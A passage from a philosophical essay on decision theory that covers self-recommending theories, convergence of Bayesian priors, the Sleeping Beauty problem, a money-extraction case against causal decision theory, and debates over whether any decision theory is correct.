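Philosophers discussed theories with this feature long before son of CDT had a name. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for yourself. The thought experiment now called Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this theory can make its followers worse off. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at spotting lies offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe, paying will be worse for her than not paying.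 If she never does what she believes will be worse for herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her there.

Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if a person who follows it would be better off as a different kind of person. If the theory also implies that people should believe some other theory, it is self-effacing. Parfit held that a theory can have both properties without failing on its own terms, because the self-interest theory is about which acts are rational and does not claim that a disposition to perform them will benefit the person who has it. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against extending this defence to moral theories. Whether the problem counts against causal decision theory (CDT) is also in dispute, but an AI able to rewrite itself might abandon CDT even if CDT were correct.

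In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms noted that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so we can ask whether a decision theory recommends its own use. Meacham later connected this question with binding, the ability to commit irrevocably to a future course of action.

One of his examples comes from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have had nearly all the apple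 and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve got into trouble because she could not bind herself, not because decision theory was at fault. Meacham notes that CDT and EDT both recommend themselves if we consider only agents that can bind themselves. A CDT agent that commits itself to one-boxing is following CDT when it makes the commitment. We could therefore describe an AI that rewrites itself on Monday as having abandoned CDT, or as having carried out a single CDT decision. Either way, it behaves the same and has the same disagreement with an agent that started from EDT.

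Meacham didn't accept the excuse, because a rule that leads Eve to disaster is not improved by the fact that she would have been fine in some other situation. He proposed a "cohesive" decision theory on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do at the beginning. In the notation used earlier, the agent scores each complete plan s by

U(s) = Σₒ P⁰ₛ(o) × V⁰(o)

where P⁰ and V⁰ come from its original probabilities and values. It then does whatever the best plan prescribes for its present situation. Such an agent has nothing to gain from a rewrite, because it already acts as if it had made one at the start. But there are causal and evidential versions of this theory too, and they still disagree about a predictor who made her forecast before the agent existed. Making CDT and EDT stable does not make them agree.

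*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests separating the question from decision theory. It proposes that cases like these involve a further consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. If so, part of what looks like a disagreement between decision theories may be a disagreement about how much to honour old commitments, which is easier to see as a difference in values.

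### Stable mistakes

A decision theory can approve of itself for bad reasons, so one stable theory can still be better than another. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, under which an agent always takes the option that comes first in the alphabet. If this agent could choose which decision theory to install, it would keep its own, because "Alphabetical" comes before "Causal" and "Logical".

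Lewis had found the same problem in theories of learning from evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he considered rules for turning evidence into degrees of belief, and called a rule "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought we should trust only immodest rules. If a consumer magazine rated a competitor above itself, readers who trusted it completely would have to switch to the competitor. But he didn't think immodesty was enough, because an unreliable method can also be immodest. He cited a crystal gazer who had seen the answer "Yes" when she looked into her ball to find out whether crystal gazing was reliable.

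He then applied the test to a family of rules from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose things come in k kinds, and we have seen n of them, of which m were of some particular kind. Carnap's rules set the probability that the next one will be of that kind at

(m + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where λ measures how cautiously the rule learns. For example, suppose an urn contains only red and black balls and the first one we draw is red. With λ = 2, the probability that the next is red is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. With λ = 0 it is 1, so a single ball has made us certain.

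Lewis proved that, on a standard measure of accuracy, exactly one rule in this family is immodest for any given sample. When everything in the sample is of one kind, as it is after a single draw, the immodest rule is the one with λ = 0. That rule gives certainty on almost no evidence, which Lewis considered clearly unreasonable. He still thought that a good rule must recommend itself, and suggested that the problem might be the measure of accuracy or the choice of family.

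Stability also depends on the agent's surroundings. Arbital describes a hypothetical being called Upsilon, who puts a million dollars in the box only for agents that one-box because they choose alphabetically. An LDT agent that expected to meet only Upsilon would turn itself into an alphabetical chooser. Conversely, CDT would be stable in a world where nobody predicted or copied anyone, since a CDT agent would have nothing to gain by changing. Cohen was right at least that what a CDT agent builds depends on what it expects to face. Writers who call LDT stable have in mind problems in which an agent's results depend on how it behaves or would behave, whatever its reasoning.

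Even with that restriction, LDT's stability is a conjecture. To apply LDT, an agent has to work out what would follow if its own decision procedure gave a different output, which is like working out what would follow if 91 were prime. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of how to do this. Without one, Yudkowsky could not have justified a claim much stronger than "seem to be."

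An agent with a stable but mistaken theory might still correct it through the kind of philosophical reasoning Dai had in mind. He thought an AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself this way. In 2012 Yudkowsky had been sceptical of such plans, arguing that people who don't know how to solve a philosophical problem are unlikely to know that some computation will solve it correctly. Dai took the opposite view, though he saw a serious risk that an AI would do the philosophy badly. He worried less that it would settle on CDT or son of CDT than that it would make a subtler error, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains by committing first to a deal in its own favour.

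## Prior probabilities as a test case

The critic in the LessWrong exchange compared decision theory with epistemology, where Bayesian agents start from a prior, update it on what they observe, and converge only with others in the same class. The comparison's usefulness depends on how far such agents actually converge and on whether anything like evidence for a decision theory can exist.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

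Suppose three agents watch someone toss a coin whose bias, or chance of landing heads, they don't know. Two of them have priors from the Beta family, which has two parameters, a and b. After n tosses with k heads, an agent with a Beta(a, b) prior expects heads on the next toss with probability

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior over a coin's bias predicts as if it had already seen a heads and b tails before the tossing began. Suppose one agent has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, and another has a Beta(10, 1) prior, which leans heavily towards heads. At first, the first agent expects heads with probability 0.5 and the second with probability about 0.91. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, their probabilities are 71/102, about 0.70, and 80/111, about 0.72.

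The last agent is certain that the coin is fair. It gave at least 70 heads a chance of about 1 in 25,000, so it treats the result as a remarkable coincidence. It still gives heads a probability of 0.5 and always will.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. In the theorem, two agents watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If the first gives zero probability to every event that the second does, the first is certain that their probabilities for all future events will become as close as you like. If they give zero probability to exactly the same events, both are certain of this. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* goes through the proof.

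The two Beta agents meet the condition with each other. The agent that is certain the coin is fair does not meet it with either of them, because it gives probability 1 to the share of heads settling at exactly one half, while the Beta agents give probability 0 to the share settling at any exact value.

The theorem has two limitations. "Certain" means certain according to the agent's own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the agent gave the actual world zero probability. Agreement can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watching a coin with a bias of 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were only about 0.01 apart, but their probabilities for some claims about the long run still differed by 0.23.

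Some Bayesians use such theorems to answer the charge that a freely chosen prior makes science subjective. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) gives this answer, and says that agreement between people is arguably the best proxy we have for objectivity.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, think the theorem assumes too much of the agreement it is supposed to explain. They deny that rationality requires anyone to meet its condition, since nobody has said whose assignments of probability zero we ought to share. Nor can everyone avoid assigning zeros, because when there is a continuum of possibilities, as with the bias of a coin, every prior has to give some of them probability zero.

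A finite amount of shared evidence can also push rational agents apart. Suppose one agent gives a probability of 0.1 to Mars once having had life, and another gives 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin. Consider the claim that either the coin landed heads and Mars had life, or it landed tails and Mars didn't. Both agents give this claim a probability of 0.5. When they learn that the coin landed heads, the first drops to 0.1 and the second rises to 0.9. The coin only reveals their existing disagreement about Mars. In general, evidence drives two agents further apart on a hypothesis when the more doubtful one thinks the evidence is less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the other thinks it is more likely.

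The philosopher John Earman anticipated the critic's classes when he considered the idea that decisions about what gets zero probability help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question. If a community is defined as a group of people who assign zero probability to the same things, of course its members expect to converge, and this tells us nothing about actual scientists. The critic's guess that all actual minds fall into one class is a substantive claim, but it needs evidence about those minds.

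### What more evidence leaves open

The claimant had named the choice of a universal prior as something else that might be subjective. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, hoping that it would suit any subject matter. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints out observations, and shorter programs get more weight. The probability of a string of observations x is

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

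where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits.

How long a program is depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any reference machine can imitate any other if we first feed it a translator. If the translator is c bits long, no hypothesis needs more than c extra bits, and so for machines U and V,

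M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

whatever x is. The two priors agree up to a constant factor, and neither gives zero to anything the other allows. Different universal priors therefore converge as data come in, a standard reply to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

But a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10³⁰. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. This estimate is sensible on some convoluted machine where "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program. No past observation counts against that program, since it makes the same predictions as ordinary physics about everything up to this moment. Opening the door would settle the matter, but Matolcsi wants to know first whether that is safe.

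*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) answers that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that we can make any sequence long by putting all scientific knowledge in front of it. This works if we fix the machines before the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the complexity of a given sequence can differ by any amount between two machines. So someone who already has the data, however much there is, can still find a machine that makes it probable that Bigfoot is next door.

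No actual mind can use a universal prior, because no computer can calculate one. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg proves this by building, for any computable method, a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is one to which the method gave a probability of at most 0.5. The method never learns to predict this sequence, though another computable method, designed for exactly this sequence, would predict it perfectly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the usual defences of universal priors are in tension, because the priors converge but can't be computed, and their computable approximations need not converge.

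Evidence also leaves open how an agent should reason about its own place in the world. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Some philosophers think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

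Two rules generalise these answers. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies in the agent's situation, which leads to 1/3. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent thinks of itself as a random member of whatever group of observers exists and gives a hypothesis no extra weight for implying a larger group, which leads to 1/2. Both sides already expect heads on half the tosses and at a third of the wakings, so repeating the experiment a million times would not persuade either. Erica and Chloe likewise agreed about how much money Newcomb's players would win.

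Bets don't settle it either. If Beauty can bet on heads at every waking, she breaks even when a win pays $2 and a loss costs $1, since she would win once or lose twice. That suggests 1/3. But Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator comes up "yes", which it does with probability p. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, all she wants is to eat at least one. Betting on the coin gives her a 1/2 chance of that, and the generator gives her

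½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²)

The two are equal when p is about 0.382. So the confidence in heads we would attribute to her depends on how much she values an experience that she repeats and forgets.

### Priors as degrees of caring

Dai had earlier suggested, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, that a prior might be a kind of value. He wanted to explain what probabilities mean before an agent has observed anything. They should then represent total ignorance, but it seems impossible to write down a prior that contains no information. For example, anyone examining a universal prior could work out which reference machine it used, yet an agent that has seen nothing has no reason to favour one machine.

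Dai considered several readings of the prior. One possible world may be real, with the prior measuring our beliefs about which it is, or all of them may be real, with the prior measuring our beliefs about which one we are in. Some worlds may also be more real than others. The numbers look arbitrary on all three readings. Dai leaned towards a fourth, on which all possible worlds are real and the prior measures how much the agent cares about each. The agent can calculate as before, since probabilities and utilities are multiplied together anyway, and arbitrary numbers are less of a problem because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this might only turn a hard problem into a problem about values, which may never be solved.

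One commenter asked whether the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste, and why, if we can choose a prior, we shouldn't choose one on which everything turns out the way we want. Dai answered that people don't do this because it isn't the prior they have, just as they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He asked the commenter to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter wouldn't then put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai suggested, he presumably already cares more about simple worlds.

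I think this explains why most of us don't reason wishfully, but it doesn't show that someone who does is making a mistake. On Dai's reading, Matolcsi's friend may simply care a lot about worlds with Bigfoot in the next room.

Another commenter asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. She would say that the coin almost certainly landed tails in her own world, so her probability can't measure how much she cares about each world. The reply in the discussion was that a probability also reflects how much her actions can influence a world. That seems reasonable, but it means that a probability updated on evidence can't measure caring alone.

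If Dai is right about priors, the critic's comparison undermines the critic's own position, because being like a prior would be a way of being like a value. But an attitude with no right answer can still lead to convergence in practice. In the coin example, agents with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 1) priors would make almost identical bets after 100 tosses, even if their priors measured only what they cared about.

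### Can the same evidence support different opinions?

Philosophers have long disputed how far evidence determines what we should think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines the uniqueness thesis as the claim that, for any body of evidence, rationality requires one particular state of opinion. Epistemic permissivists deny this.

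Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005. Suppose the evidence at a trial made it rational to believe the defendant is guilty, and equally rational to believe he is innocent. A juror could then apparently do just as well by taking a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random as by thinking about the evidence. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, replied that people have their own standards for weighing evidence. By the juror's standards, careful thought is likely to lead her to the truth and the pill isn't. I find this convincing up to a point, but a juror with different standards can say the same about hers, much as Lewis's crystal gazer could vouch for her crystal ball.

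Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives an example with hardly any evidence. His six-year-old godson knew the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election and almost nothing else about it. The boy could assign each candidate a probability of one third. He could also split his confidence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, which gives Joe a half and each of the others a quarter. It is hard to see why rationality would require one division and forbid the other.

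Pettigrew's main argument treats choosing a prior as a decision in which only accuracy counts. An agent can't maximise expected accuracy before it has any probabilities, so it needs a different rule. Pettigrew favours a generalised form of the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of how well it might turn out. In the simplest case, the agent considers a single proposition, the penalty for error is the squared distance from the truth, and the weight is split between the best case and the worst. If the best case gets a weight of 0.7, the agent should start with a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, which score equally well. If it gets 0.5 or less, the agent should start at 0.5. Pettigrew follows William James in holding that many attitudes to this sort of risk are rational.

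On this account, an agent's prior comes partly from something like a value and partly from a decision rule. That makes it harder to use priors as an independent standard for judging decision theories.

Values might affect belief even if there were only one rational probability for each claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from Thomas Kelly in which believing a truth has value R, believing a falsehood has value −W, and suspending judgement has value 0. Believing a claim is then worthwhile if its probability is above W/(R + W). If the probability is 0.65, someone with R = 2 and W = 3 should believe the claim because their threshold is 0.6, but someone with R = 1 and W = 2 should suspend judgement because their threshold is about 0.67.

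People can come to agree even if permissivism is true, since the two Beta agents might both be rational at the start and still agree after enough tosses. They can also go on disagreeing if uniqueness is true, because the agent that is certain the coin is fair might be irrational forever.

### What would count as evidence for a decision theory?

The critic's analogy works only if some evidence bears on decision theories the way tosses bear on beliefs about a coin. The obvious candidate is a record of how people fare. Suppose 1,000 people play Newcomb's game, half of them take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

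| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 495 players, $1,000,000 each | 5 players, $0 each | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 5 players, $1,001,000 each | 495 players, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

An agent that learned by comparing average winnings would end up taking one box. But comparing averages is already reasoning as EDT recommends. A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the box fixed and compares only players whose boxes had the same contents. Whether the box was full or empty, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. Data from a million more players would make both comparisons more precise, but they would still favor different choices.

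Arguments are a better candidate. People do change their minds about decision theory after hearing about the twin prisoner's dilemma or the baseball bettor, and some of what they learn is mathematics that everyone can check. Both sides can accept a proof that a CDT agent would rewrite itself, but they are less likely to agree about whether this counts against CDT, just as Erica and Chloe disagreed about what the one-boxers' wealth showed. Coins don't raise this problem, because everyone agrees how often a coin with a bias of 0.7 lands heads. If people disagree about which view an argument supports, hearing the same arguments could move their opinions further apart, as Nielsen and Stewart's condition for polarisation suggests.

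It is also unclear what would put two decision theories in the same class. They might belong together if their followers would rewrite themselves into the same thing, but CDT and EDT agents would not, and neither would two CDT agents who rewrite themselves on different days. Or they might belong together if they recommend the same choices in every problem their followers will face. By that standard, nearly all decision theories are in the same class for someone who only ever decides whether to carry an umbrella. But these followers would agree from the outset, without experience playing any part.

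The closest match in decision theory to sharing zeros is probably open-mindedness. An agent could divide its confidence among several decision theories and shift it in response to new arguments. Agents that took the same theories seriously, and roughly agreed about which arguments support them, might well converge. The critic may have had something like this in mind, and it would fit Dai's hope that an AI could work out decision theory by doing good philosophy. New arguments would not help an agent that gave the right theory zero probability, but neither would new evidence help the agent that is certain the coin is fair.

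The comparison helps the critic most when the priors are like those of the two Beta agents, whose disagreement shrinks as they see more tosses. The difference between CDT and EDT looks more like the dispute over Sleeping Beauty, where everyone expects the same observations. That dispute belongs to one of the parts of epistemology where values are hardest to exclude.

The distant twin is an even harder case for the critic than the agent that is certain that a coin is fair, because onlookers can watch that agent lose its bets. When a CDT agent and an EDT agent disagree about whether to cooperate with a twin whom no signal can reach, neither will ever observe anything that depends on what the twin did.

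## Whether there is a correct decision theory

Even if a CDT agent and an EDT agent never agree about the distant twin, one of them could still be right. Or there may be no correct answer, as many people believe about questions of value.

People make choices to get what they want, so if the followers of one decision theory reliably got more of what they wanted, that would be some reason to think the theory correct. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more than two-boxers. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million dollars, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

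### A bet that loses money

Lewis's answer is easier to accept because a two-boxer misses out on money but doesn't lose any. He leaves with $1,000, and since he expects the opaque box to be empty, he would never pay more than that to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a CDT agent hands over money it could have kept.

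In their case, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him to leave. Both of them think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. If he buys a box, it therefore contains money with probability 0.25, and buying it is worth

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An EDT agent keeps its dollar, and so does an LDT agent.

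A CDT agent uses the probabilities it had before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be its probability that she predicted it would buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that box, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1,

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

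which is at least 1. At least one box must then have a chance of 1/2 or more, and buying it seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50. So the agent buys it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and, like any onlooker, expects this to lose him $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, which suggests that the fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

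The seller doesn't need much skill to profit, which answers a causal decision theorist who might object that nobody is so predictable. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time about which box the buyer will take, and puts $2.10 in the other box. A CDT agent still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least 0.5 × 2.10 = $1.05 and buys it, while the seller pays out 0.45 × 2.10, or about $0.95, on average. If the buyer is a computer program that doesn't use randomness, the seller can run a copy of its code and predict it perfectly.

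A buyer who tossed a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT in its usual form never gives an agent a reason to toss one. A seller who could see the buyer reach for a coin might also empty both boxes, which would give a CDT agent a causal reason not to toss it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a different version of CDT, on which an option must have the highest expected utility according to the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. An agent about to buy box 1 believes that box 1 is probably empty and box 2 probably full, so it would rather buy box 2. An agent about to buy nothing believes that both are probably full, so it would rather buy a box. Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit and does better than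 an EDT agent. If the seller can foresee this, no choice is stable, though Schwarz says that buying nothing still seems better than buying a box.

A more cautious CDT agent could also avoid the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one that uses several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set least favourable to it. This agent buys neither box, because each is probably empty on at least one set, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that in a closely related case CDT recommends the risky option only to agents that don't mind risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is neutral about risk. If an attitude to risk is a sort of value, the buyer's loss may come partly from its values.

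They call the case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it is a strong one, since even Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box. But EDT, LDT and the revised versions of CDT all avoid the loss, at least in the original case, so we can't use that case to determine which of them is correct.

### What "does better" means

In other cases, followers of CDT end up richer. In the baseball bets, the CDT agent gained $7 on average and the EDT agent lost $7. Schwarz uses this result to argue that comparing winnings proves too much. He imagines a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT. He thinks such comparisons count only when everyone faces the same choice.

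One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether they face the same choice. Erica, who one-boxes, can say that the rules were the same for everyone, while Chloe, who two-boxes, can say that Erica had more money in front of her. At the end of *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe concludes that rational agents are marked by how much wealth they create in the long run, not how much they have. Taking the second box creates an extra $1,000, so Chloe does better by this measure, but Erica has no reason to accept the measure. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view that the one-boxers' wealth does not resolve the dispute.

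In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Peter Gerdes lists eight things we could mean by calling one decision theory better than another. Two of them rank CDT and EDT in opposite orders. We could ask which choice a miracle should produce if it overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice. Or we could ask which actual agents do better, those who choose as CDT recommends or those who choose as EDT recommends. The table applies both questions to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, where p is the probability that the opaque box is full.

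| What we compare | Take one box | Take both boxes | Which theory does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices produced by a miracle after the forecast | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | CDT |
| Agents who actually make each choice | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT |

Other items on the list concern agents who adopt a theory and programmers who build agents to reason in a certain way. We might also imagine that the miracle happens when someone programs the agent. If the predictor scans the agent after that, one-boxing does better than two-boxing.

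The same ambiguity arises in the twin prisoner's dilemma, as Ben Garfinkel points out in *Realism and Rationality*. Suppose both twins are defectors who get $1,000 each. If only one had been born a cooperator, that twin would have got nothing, but if both had been, each would have got $1,000,000.

Gerdes doesn't think we can rely on intuition about who did better. He invents Floating Decision Theory, which is like CDT except that it tells someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would have excellent results, but it isn't a real option. He thinks Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, because we have to treat the agent as free to take either option while assuming a predictor already knows which it will take.

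In his view, once we have said exactly what we want from a decision theory, there is nothing left to debate. He compares arguments about the best decision theory to arguments about the best programming language, rather than ones about the structure of benzene. One commenter replied that before anyone knew about elements and molecules, people had several rough ways of classifying materials, each useful for some purposes, and could easily have concluded that none was best. Another commenter thought this comparison would work only if the aim of decision theory were to build useful agents, which is not how most people argue about it.

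Gerdes has shown that "does better" is ambiguous and that people can talk past each other as a result. But a realist can reply that only one comparison, whether one of the eight or another, matters when an agent is deciding what to do. Gerdes acknowledges that his argument is a strong initial case, not a proof.

### Why winning isn't enough

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni consider four meanings of "performance" in *Winning isn't enough*, and argue that performance gives little guidance even when we specify which one we mean.

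The least controversial requirement is that an agent shouldn't choose a series of acts when it is certain that another would be better. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday fails this test, but agents with very different decision theories or priors pass it. Matolcsi's friend, who thinks there may well be a Bigfoot in the next room, could pass it too if his bets were consistent. Some philosophers think failing it isn't necessarily irrational. On Brian Hedden's view, a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday are separate decision-makers, so the buyer who opts out is like a wife who pays to keep her husband away from the seller.

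An agent might instead aim to do well in the long run by trying several strategies and keeping those that work. This requires that it can observe the outcomes it cares about and try again after a failure. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, point out that someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may be unable to do either.

People also recommend a method because it has worked before. We then need a reason to expect its success to carry over to new cases, since instinct, for example, could be a good guide to people's characters but a poor guide to share prices. If that reason is itself a record of success, we need another reason to trust that record.

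The last possibility is that a good theory recommends the acts that already seem right to us. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this gives up on judging acts by their consequences. They conclude that we have to rely partly on principles we accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds a similar problem with that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If an outcome depends on a choice whenever the choice is evidence for it, EDT will often do better. And a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz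 knows of no neutral standard by which functional decision theory always wins.

Schwarz describes cases in which he thinks functional decision theory gives plainly bad advice. In one, a person can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom bother people who are known to refuse. Schwarz objects that the person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't an option. A defender of the theory responded that the person deliberating may be only a hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is trying to predict. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real.

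In another case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So if the man follows the theory too, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent would reason that he already exists whatever he chooses, have no children, and be happier.

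Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both pieces of advice, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view of the blackmail case from neutral premises. But he shows that someone who wants an agent to resist blackmail needn't give it a new decision theory, because an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay even if it follows CDT.

The twin prisoner's dilemma can be handled in the same way. In Schwarz's version, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A twin who cares as much about the other's sentence as her own adds the two together. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. She can't do worse by staying silent, so if she follows CDT, she will stay silent unless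 she is certain that the other will confess.

### What to do and what to build

Part of the dispute arises because people use the name of a decision theory both for a standard of right action, which defines which choices are rational, and for a decision procedure, the process by which an agent makes its choices. Garfinkel thinks that philosophers usually mean a standard by CDT, while writers on LessWrong switch between the two. He adds that it makes sense to ask how well a procedure performs, but not how well a standard does.

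Someone who accepts CDT as a standard may therefore not want to build an agent that uses it as a procedure. Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT is designing an AI that will play Newcomb's game with predictors who examine it once it is finished. She should make it a one-boxer, for the same reason that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to one-box against the late predictor. Engineers who accept EDT or LDT would also make it a one-boxer, so they could all approve the same design while disagreeing about whether the AI acts rationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

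This removes much of the argument about performance. Garfinkel notes that supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how any agent will behave and how much money it will make. He therefore thinks there is a less than 10% chance that research into the correct standard will help prevent large AI accidents. He is more hopeful about studying procedures, though, like Gerdes, he worries that which procedure performs best depends on what we compare.

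But an engineer needs a standard to decide what to build. If a predictor has already filled the boxes based on what she knows about the engineer, an engineer who follows CDT will make the AI take both boxes, and one who follows EDT will make it take one. Agents that could rewrite themselves split in the same way over the early predictor. The distinction also doesn't help someone standing in front of the boxes who only wants to know what to do.

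### Can an anti-realist call CDT incorrect?

Garfinkel defines realism roughly as the view that there are some things we should do or think, which anti-realists deny. He noticed that many people on LessWrong who call themselves anti-realists also argue that CDT is incorrect and that some newer theory is correct. If anti-realism is true, he says, "then no decision theory is correct." He compares these people to an atheist who eagerly follows theological debates about which god is the true one.

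Anti-realists who are error theorists would accept the charge. They think that all claims about what people should do are false, so they would have to stop calling any decision theory correct. Non-cognitivists can reject the charge, because they think that sentences about what people should do aren't really claims. On a simple version of their view, "you should maximise expected utility" means something like "hurrah for maximising expected utility". Calling CDT incorrect would then express opposition to choosing as CDT recommends, and an anti-realist can oppose that without contradiction.

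Garfinkel doubts that this is what people are doing when they argue about decision theory. Simple versions of the view also have trouble with longer sentences. Someone who says "It's not true that either you should do X or you should do Y" doesn't seem to be cheering for anything. The philosopher Simon Blackburn and others have developed more elaborate versions that let non-cognitivists use words like "true" and "correct" much as everyone else does. Philosophers still dispute whether these versions succeed.

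A commenter on Garfinkel's essay offered a simpler defence. Physicists say that two things happened at the same time even though they know there is no absolute simultaneity, and everyone understands this as shorthand. "You should do X" could likewise be shorthand for a mixture of approval and claims about what will happen.

But the facts can't be all that people mean. Garfinkel takes this objection from Parfit and illustrates it with his own example. A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The chance of pleasure exactly balances the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value very slightly positive. One theorist says he should accept because he should maximise expected value. Another says he should refuse because he will almost certainly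 get only the torture. If "should" just meant "would maximise expected value", the second theorist would be making an obvious mistake, but the two seem to really disagree. Similarly, if "rational" just meant "best according to EDT", Chloe wouldn't understand the word.

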